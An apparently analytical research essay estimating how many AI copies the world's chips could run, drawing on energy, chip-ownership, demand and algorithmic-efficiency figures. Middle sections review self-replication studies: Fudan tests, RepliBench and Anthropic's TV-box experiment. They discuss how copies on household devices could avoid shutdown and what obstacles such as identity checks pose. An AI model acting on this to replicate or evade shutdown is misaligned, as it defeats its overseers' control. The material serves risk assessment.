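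Comparing a whole server with only a brain also slightly overstates the server's relative energy use. A person's body uses about 100 watts around the clock, so someone who works eight hours a day needs about 300 watt-hours of food energy for each hour worked. A shared copy already uses much less energy than that per hour. Whether it uses less per job depends on how many tokens the job takes, which is also the main uncertainty in converting copies into human-equivalent workers.

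### What companies would have to publish

DeepSeek's one-day report contained almost everything needed to calculate power per copy: the average number of servers, the tokens read and written, the share of input already in the cache and the speed each user got. If other companies published these figures for each of their models, along with the electricity each model used in their data centres, nobody would have to estimate a copy's power from chip specifications and the prices of competing models. These reports would have to include idle servers. They would also need the lengths of individual contexts as well as their total length, because a few very long conversations can take more computation than many short ones with the same total.

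Calculating energy per job would also require knowing, for each type of task, how many tokens an attempt takes, including those written by any helpers the agent starts, and how often attempts succeed. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored and suggests reporting energy per successful task. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says there is still no standard test for it. Existing tools track the energy use of one model on one set of chips, but an agent may call several models in different data centres during a job.

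## How much existing hardware new copies could use

A copy of a very large model draws roughly 25 to 60 watts when many copies share recent chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. Ten gigawatts is enough for 170 to 400 million copies. This would require every chip to be new, efficient and available, but many are older and nearly all belong to companies that bought them for a purpose.

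### Who holds the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because buyers first have to install the chips and connect them to power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if the average delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six. The other 4 to 8 million were idle, but new copies couldn't run on them until they were installed and connected to power.

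Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Anyone who wanted to run copies openly on most of the world's chips would therefore need the agreement of a few companies, most of whose chips are in the United States.

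AI developers often don't own the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running.

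| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total running. If only 12 million were running, the share rises to 51%. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which are not part of a larger internet company, used about 3.5 million. That is 22–30% of the total running, which agrees with Epoch AI's May estimate of 20–30% for the same three companies.

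The OpenAI figure is one of the firmer ones because the company published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta use the same chips for other things. Google says about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Meta uses much of its computing power for the models that choose posts and advertisements for people's feeds, about half in mid-2025 according to outside analysts.

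These developers' share has probably grown since. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world total roughly tripled, raising their combined share of the running total from 18% to about 24%. Spending in 2026 is consistent with that forecast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. Meanwhile, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a 20% share and keep growing a third faster than the world total would hold about 80% within five years.

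That still leaves most chips with somebody else. Smaller AI companies use some of them, as do people who run downloadable models such as DeepSeek's. Other chips generate images and sound, control robots, do biological research or recommend videos. Many of these chips could run a language model right away if their owners wanted, but the owners would lose whatever the chips were earning before.

### From chips to digital workers

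In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produces in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day. Both numbers are uncertain, but the second is much more so.

Epoch AI made two estimates of OpenAI's daily tokens. One assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which together did around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. That is about an eighth of what the same number of H100s could do at their rated 8-bit speed, because chips running language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

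The other method estimates daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT's users were probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for companies that connect their own software to the model, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day at the time, so the combined estimate is at least plausible.

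To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, which it took to be 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If each GPT-5 token were worth as much as one of a person's, 19 trillion tokens would equal eight hours of work by 80 million people.

Its second conversion used software tasks from METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. This conversion is the better guide because it measures finished work, but it covers only software. Epoch AI notes that the number of tokens per hour of human work varies by job. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than the human thinking time would suggest.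 The combined median of 7 million is close to the geometric midpoint of the METR range, so the thinking-speed conversion seems to have had little effect on it.

The much lower brain-based count of about 100,000 starts from the same 10²⁵ FLOP a day. That is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ every second, enough for 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. (Epoch AI's article describes this as about 500 times smaller than 7 million, but the figures it gives put the gap at 60 to 70 times.)

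Part of the gap comes from working hours. In the brain-based count, each brain thinks around the clock, while in the token counts, each digital worker works only eight hours a day. Using an eight-hour day for both would raise the brain-based count to about 350,000. The remaining factor of 20 arises because GPT-5 does its tasks with much less arithmetic than people think a brain does.

This is a reason to trust the token counts for tasks that models can already do. It is a weaker reason to trust them for an AI that could do an entire job, because the tasks GPT-5 couldn't do in 2025 may need the most computation. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

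OpenAI has added a lot of hardware since the estimate, reaching 1.74 million H100-equivalents by December 2025. It split its computing that year about evenly between inference and research. If half of that hardware ran inference and nothing else changed, Epoch AI's method would give about 13 million digital workers. If all 16 million H100-equivalents then running had done the same work as OpenAI's inference chips, they would have matched about 230 million people. With the estimate's 90% interval carried over, the range is 13 million to 10 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Li and Bye's upper bound, for agents that run on cheap models, is nearly 2 billion.

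Seven million digital workers wouldn't transform the economy even if they could do every job, because the world's working population is hundreds of times larger. But the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees between them, so if OpenAI's digital workers could do those employees' jobs, OpenAI could assign 700 to each job.

### Whether the chips are busy

None of these estimates shows that the hardware is unused. The closest thing to a measure of spare capacity is Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of the number of tokens the world's newest chips could produce with the number people want.

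The supply estimate covers 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 on requests with 8,000 tokens of input, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second, enough for about 570 million copies running at 35 tokens per second each. The total falls to 6 billion tokens per second, or about 170 million copies, with 25,000 tokens of input, and to 500 million tokens per second, or about 14 million copies, with 128,000.

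Actual use appears to be much lower. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Exponential View, a technology newsletter, puts the figure for all providers at about 5 billion. Most of those are input tokens. If input outnumbers output by eight to one, as Epoch AI assumed for Google, the world's models generate about 560 million tokens per second, less than 3% of the highest supply figure.

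Epoch AI's supply figure is what the chips could do if every one of them ran the same mid-sized model, in well-filled batches, all day, so it doesn't mean that 97% of them are idle. Developers use many chips for training and experiments, and some of the models people pay for probably take several times as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6. An operator also needs enough chips for the busiest hour, so some are lightly used at night. New copies could use some of this spare capacity, since a half-full batch has room for more copies of the same model.

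Epoch AI also estimated how large demand could become, using software engineers, who use AI more than almost anyone. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all the daily users ranged between Meta's average and Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

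Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold a year. How soon demand catches up depends mainly on how much text each request contains. If demand is already 4 billion tokens per second and the supply for short requests starts at 20 billion, demand catches up after about 18 months, at about 120 billion. For requests of 25,000 tokens, it catches up in less than five months. For requests of 128,000 tokens, supply is already only an eighth of demand. If demand instead starts at 200 million tokens per second, it takes more than four years to catch up with the supply for short requests.

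The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this comparison. It comes from the growth in tokens that Google and other providers process, and those totals combine input and output tokens from both small and large models. If most of the growth came from brief search summaries written by small models, it would need far fewer chips than the same growth in coding agents. Prices also changed during the period, and better software raised demand by making AI useful for more things but lowered it by letting small models do what once needed large ones. Epoch AI describes its estimates as highly uncertain and concludes only that demand is probably growing faster than supply.

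Supply has also grown faster than the May study expected, at least for agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' combined speed at 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, demand in the example above would still catch up, but in about 25 months instead of 18.

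Companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence of scarcity than either growth rate. Anthropic reduced how much its customers could use at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

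The Colossus deal shows that one developer had a whole data centre to spare and another was willing to pay a great deal for it. Spare hardware on that scale probably doesn't stay spare for long. But a company that limits customers' usage in the afternoon may well have idle chips at four in the morning, and an AI agent with no deadline could use them.

A 30% rise in rents would also do little to stop people from running valuable copies. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 for an engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. Even if the model's whole cost rose by 30%, it would be at most $13. Many new copies can therefore still run in a crowded market if they do expensive work.

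### Replication tests on ordinary machines

Smaller models can run outside data centres. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested how small a self-replicating system could be. Their first experiments, in late 2024, used two downloadable models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs two H100s. Storing the parameters at four bits each reduces this to about 35 gigabytes.

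In the larger set of tests that followed in 2025, 11 of 32 systems created a working, separate copy of themselves. The smallest of the successful models had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. It would take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 7 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and the 7-gigabyte version would fit in the memory of many gaming graphics cards. Systems built on generally more capable models were better at replicating, and some worked around missing software or hardware on the new machine.

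The UK's AI Security Institute reached a more cautious conclusion in the same year. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 groups and found that none posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. The models could start machines rented from cloud companies, but they had trouble with customer identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

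The two results are compatible, because Pan and colleagues gave the system a machine to copy itself to, while *RepliBench* included the tasks of obtaining a machine and staying on it. For a large model, the cost lies in these tasks, since a copy that can't pay the rent on its hardware will lose it, even if it copied itself successfully.

The best model in *RepliBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. A model could meet this standard by succeeding in only 7% of its attempts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and models have improved a lot since, so the results are now a better guide to which parts of the job were hard than to what current models can do.

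### A language model on TV boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, tested whether small models could run and set up copies of themselves on cheap household devices far weaker than a personal computer. It focused on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes one test of capacity alone, in which researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so the researchers divided the model among the boxes and each ran a small piece of it.

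Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens per second. Users of the leading models typically got 30 to 60 tokens per second in spring 2026. At Saxton's speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. The average software repair in Luo and colleagues' tests used 51,000 tokens, which would take a day and a half to write, even if the model read the code instantly and got everything right.

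The 15 boxes generate about 34,000 tokens in a full day. That is about a seventh of the 240,000 tokens that Epoch AI estimates for a person's thinking in a working day, and at most a twenty-fourth of the tokens GPT-5 needed to match a day of software work.

Large numbers of boxes don't make up for this. A million boxes could run about 67,000 copies of the model, which together would write 26,000 tokens per second. The 72-chip Nvidia rack that Epoch AI studied should write about 400,000 tokens per second with a model almost 40 times the size. If the boxes take turns processing each token, most are idle at any moment and could in principle work on other copies' tokens. Even if this kept every box busy, a million of them would write only about 390,000 tokens per second, roughly as much as one rack. Matching all the racks in Epoch AI's supply estimate would take about 50 billion boxes, or six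 for every person on Earth.

In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get inference running on unfamiliar types of hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9. Cheap devices differ a great deal, and an ordinary program works only on the types its author planned for. If a model can work out how to run on new types, its copies can use more of the world's devices.

In a simulated network of eight devices, no small model could complete the whole process. Most of the downloadable models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices, in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 needs better hardware than those devices had, and it is much too big for a TV box.

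Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close quickly. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to up to 84% in later ones. This required no extra hardware except storage for the notes.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models, that the researchers had told the models to spread, and that the target devices had no login protection. The objection is fair for the success rates, which Zhou and Freeman themselves treat as an upper bound. They also wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But the objection doesn't affect the result with the TV boxes, which concerns only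 whether the hardware could run the model and how fast.

Zhou and Freeman project that a small replicator would spread slowly, with the number of devices doubling over days. That is slow for malicious software but much faster than the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, which takes about seven months to double. With a doubling time of three days, 15 devices would become about 16 million in two months, if that many suitable devices existed and nobody interfered. At the speed of the test, they would together write at most 6 million tokens per second, the same output as 15 racks. Growth would stop when the suitable devices ran out, because copying the model doesn't produce more devices.

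Household devices add almost nothing to the amount of work AI can do. They matter because they belong to millions of people, so nobody can switch them all off at once, whereas a data centre's owner can cut its power. A copy would run slowly on these devices, but that would be enough if it only had to avoid being shut down.

### What small copies can't do

The slow copies would also be much less capable than the models in data centres. Saxton ran a 768-megabyte version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it a few rules and a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one evening's experiment with an old model, but it suggests that hardware that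 can run a language model may not be able to run a useful one.

Frontier models are far too large for such devices. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan. At four bits each, 5 trillion parameters would fill the entire memory of 625 TV boxes (2,500 gigabytes), leaving none for the boxes' own software or the copy's conversation. The same model would fit on 14 of the chips in the Nvidia rack, which in practice means two eight-chip servers.

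An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argued that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. According to the same article, moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would probably attract attention. Both points are convincing for a model spreading between office computers. They are weaker for a model with money to rent servers, since two servers are a very small part of what cloud companies rent out every day.

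Better small models will narrow the difference in ability, but they won't make a TV box faster. A small model in 2027 may be as capable as a frontier model was in 2025 and still take 43 minutes to write a page on one. Personal computers with good graphics cards can run models of the size that succeeded in the Fudan tests at a usable speed, and they may be the largest pool of useful hardware outside the data centres.

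### Measuring the hardware that is really available

Cloud companies already know how busy their chips are. If they published hourly figures, split into training, inference and other work, outsiders could see how many chips are idle at night and how many are doing less valuable work. The figures would have to show how full the batches are as well as whether the chips are switched on, because a chip can be busy all day and still have room for dozens more copies. They would also need to cover chips that buyers have received but not installed, which could account for a fifth to two-fifths of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

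How many of the chips already in use could run new copies depends on how quickly a new user could get them and at what price. That depends partly on rental contracts. A chip that a customer has reserved for three years is less readily available than one rented by the hour, even if both are equally busy. A record of the prices at which customers give up their chips would show how far the number of copies could grow before rents equaled what the copies earn.

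Estimating the capacity outside data centres would require counting the personal computers and other devices in use by memory, speed and the time they spend switched on and connected, then measuring how many tokens per second typical ones produce with models that can do useful work. Zhou and Freeman's 0.39 comes from one measurement of one model on one type of box. Running the same model on a few dozen common devices would show whether the world's household hardware is equivalent to a few server racks or a few thousand.

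## How far better software can replace extra hardware

The number of running copies could grow even if chip production stopped, because the computation needed for a given job falls from year to year. If it falls by a factor of three each year, chips that can run 1 million copies today could run 27 million copies of the same ability in three years. In the growth relation, this has the same effect on the number of copies as buying 27 times as many chips.

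### Four ways to make a copy cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the hardware needed is to run a smaller model. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Small models are normally less capable, but developers can close part of the gap by distillation or by training the small model on far more text. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla rule to save computation later. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the same training computation produces a model a tenth of the size, which needs about a tenth of the computation to run but is somewhat less capable.

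Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. Using four bits instead of sixteen, as Kimi K2.6 does, cuts the memory for the weights and the time spent reading them to a quarter. Further savings are limited because only four bits per parameter remain to be cut.

Kimi K2.6's mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic on its weights about 31-fold. For an 8,000-token request, that arithmetic takes 0.7 milliseconds on Epoch AI's idealised rack, compared with about 22 milliseconds if the model used every parameter. The saving is smaller when compared with an equally capable model that uses all its parameters, because a model that used all trillion would probably be more capable than Kimi K2.6. The rack must still hold all the weights in memory.

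In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared downloadable models of the two designs on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models that use all their parameters were the cheapest way to get a low score, but their error rate stopped falling at about 40%. Mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at higher scores. They were also often newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

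The fourth method, speculative decoding, makes a model generate text three times as fast, but only when the chips spend most of their time reading memory. It helps much less when the processors are already busy, because each wrong guess by the small drafting model wastes arithmetic. Since the gain depends on how busy the processors are, multiplying the four savings together would not give the correct total.

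Only some of these methods help an AI run more copies of itself, rather than of a different model. Speculative decoding works with existing weights. So does storing the weights in fewer bits, though this loses some accuracy. A distilled model has different weights, and a developer normally has to choose a mixture-of-experts design before training. Most of the long-run savings therefore go to whoever needs a certain ability and will accept any model that has it.

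### Price, computation and energy

Gundlach and colleagues measured the combined effect of all such improvements from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer. They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell among the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

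The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval about 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics (about 5 to 26). On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, it fell by a factor of 4.7, but the data are so sparse that the interval includes no fall.

Prices can fall without any change in the computation needed, because sellers cut their profit margins and chips get cheaper. To reduce the effect of changing margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with downloadable weights. Any company can offer these models, so competition keeps their prices near cost. Those prices fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. Hardware of a given performance was getting about 30% cheaper each year, and after adjusting for that, the computation needed fell by a factor of a little over three a year.

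Even this figure depends on users switching to the best-value model. Across all the downloadable models in the data, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were trying to improve other things, such as speed.

Electricity use seems to have fallen more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on AI that runs on local machines, in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 after accounting for hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year.

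*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year.

| At a fixed level of ability | Fall per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running the model | 5- to 10-fold | 2024–25 |
| Computation to run the model | about 3-fold | 2024–25 |
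| Energy to run the model, allowing for hardware | about 1.8-fold | 2023–25 |
| Computation to train the model | about 2.8-fold | 2012–23 |

The similar figures for training and running are partly a coincidence. Under the 20-token rule, a model's size grows with the square root of its training computation, so a 2.8-fold reduction in training computation reduces the computation needed to run the model only about 1.7-fold. Better training data can bring these savings without any change in the model's design. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han combined public datasets and model designs from different years, and found that from 2019 to 2025 better data reduced training computation 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

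*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation, and estimates that this computation fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate is probably higher partly because latecomers can learn from the methods and outputs of models that already have the ability. This rate may be more relevant to anyone who wants to reproduce an existing ability.

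Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled the GPQA Diamond result with three estimates from training and got an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. A reasonable central estimate is that the computation needed to run a fixed ability falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed a factor of ten, partly based on prices. With a factor of three, their AI population would grow 7.5-fold a year rather than 25-fold.

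### The room left for improvement

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that software could still improve about a trillionfold, or 12 factors of ten.

Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI training could become by starting from the human brain, which does about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. It expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be five factors of ten less efficient than a person at learning. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 factors of ten for this, which gives 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

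GPT-6 Astra used only about 10²⁷ FLOP. If it is as capable as Forethought assumed GPT-6 would be, the first gap shrinks to three factors of ten and the midpoint to ten. The allowance for improving on the brain is mostly judgement, and Forethought describes the whole note as rough.

The estimate is also for training efficiency. By the square-root rule, a gain of 12 factors of ten in training would cut the compute needed to run a model by about six factors of ten. If running efficiency improves threefold a year, reaching that limit would take nearly 13 years. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop the savings this decade unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

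Forethought measures progress in chips by operations per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that current technology could improve about 200-fold. A copy that draws 25 to 60 watts today would then draw 0.1 to 0.3 watts. Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, gives a more distant limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times today's 10¹³. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

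Better chips don't help AI copies multiply on a fixed stock of hardware, because somebody has to manufacture them. Forethought counts the number of chips separately, and estimates that energy captured on Earth could support about 300,000 times today's AI power use.

### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record on each test cost 3 to 18 times more each year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high-effort setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

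Much of the extra cost comes from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. When Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant, about half of the progress among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond disappeared. The reduction was smaller in mathematics and software.

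The growth relation gives very different results for the two cases. The table assumes that sellers' margins stay the same and that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, so a 3- to 18-fold rise in price means a 4.3- to 26-fold rise in computation. The last column uses the 2.6-fold yearly growth in the chips' combined speed.

| | Computation per task after a year | Tasks on the same chips | Tasks with 2.6 times the chips |
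|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability | one-third | 3 times as many | 7.8 times as many |
| Record score, low estimate | 4.3 times | 77% fewer | 40% fewer |
| Record score, high estimate | 26 times | 96% fewer | 90% fewer |

The figures for record scores come from only five to seven models per test, and companies trying to set a record may spend more than any customer would. But the direction of the trend is probably right for 2024 and 2025. Each year, the world's chips could run many more copies of the previous year's best AI, but fewer copies of the current best at full effort.

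An AI ability that is expensive when new becomes cheap after a while. If the first AI able to do a job needs 100 times too much computation to be worth running, a threefold reduction each year would make it practical in about four years. It could happen sooner, since the price of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

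Longer contexts can also cancel years of savings. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack generates less than a tenth as much text when it reads 128,000 tokens for each answer instead of 25,000. At threefold savings a year, making up for that would take more than two years, although the loss is smaller for agents that reuse cached text.

Cheaper AI also attracts more use. If the computation for a job falls threefold and people request five times as many jobs, total computation rises by two-thirds. Uber's token use grew far faster than its price per token fell, and the software developer Simon Willison mentions stories in 2026 of companies surprised by how large their staff's AI bills were. The extra use fills the capacity that better software has freed, so operators need new chips sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies the chips can run.

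### Whether software research needs more chips

The research behind these savings also uses chips. If AI systems could do the research themselves, each improvement would let more of them run on the same chips and find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. It would be the fastest way to increase the number of copies without new hardware.

Researchers at Epoch AI object that AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and that tests need computing power. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a formula for two inputs:

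speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is computing power, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. In that case, if *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the term with *L* approaches zero, and progress never exceeds 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting speed.

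A study of American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used as an example, implies a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Progress would then slow as the remaining ideas got harder to find.

Tom Davidson of Forethought answers this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that factory studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. He adds that AI researchers could redesign their methods to use less computing power, for instance by running smaller experiments or stopping poor ones early.

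Davidson also argues that more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and those models keep growing. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because total computing power grew enormously over the same ten years.

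Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times the starting speed, and at 0 there is no ceiling. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold in under a year.

Tadepalli notes that estimates of ρ for AI research range from perfect complements to substitutes. Much depends on whether the second input, alongside labour, is raw computing power or experiments near the size of the largest models. The price of raw computing power has fallen relative to wages, and AI companies have still spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the price of these large experiments has risen, and spending more on something as its price rises suggests that researchers can't do without it.

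*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theory in which software progress depends heavily on hardware. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Under this theory, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons.

Tadepalli leaves experiments aside and asks whether efficiency improves fast enough for AI research to sustain itself. Without efficiency gains, AI that could do more kinds of research would only spread the same chips over more tasks. For research to sustain itself, efficiency must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the growth in research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45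 to 2.52.

The conclusion is sensitive to the efficiency estimate. Using only the GPQA Diamond figure of about 3.2-fold a year gives 1.36, while 1.8-fold would give about 0.7. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability. Adding a limit on experiments could only make an explosion less likely.

Past efficiency gains may also overstate what better software could achieve on fixed hardware, because some methods work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain looks 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the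 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the real correction is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

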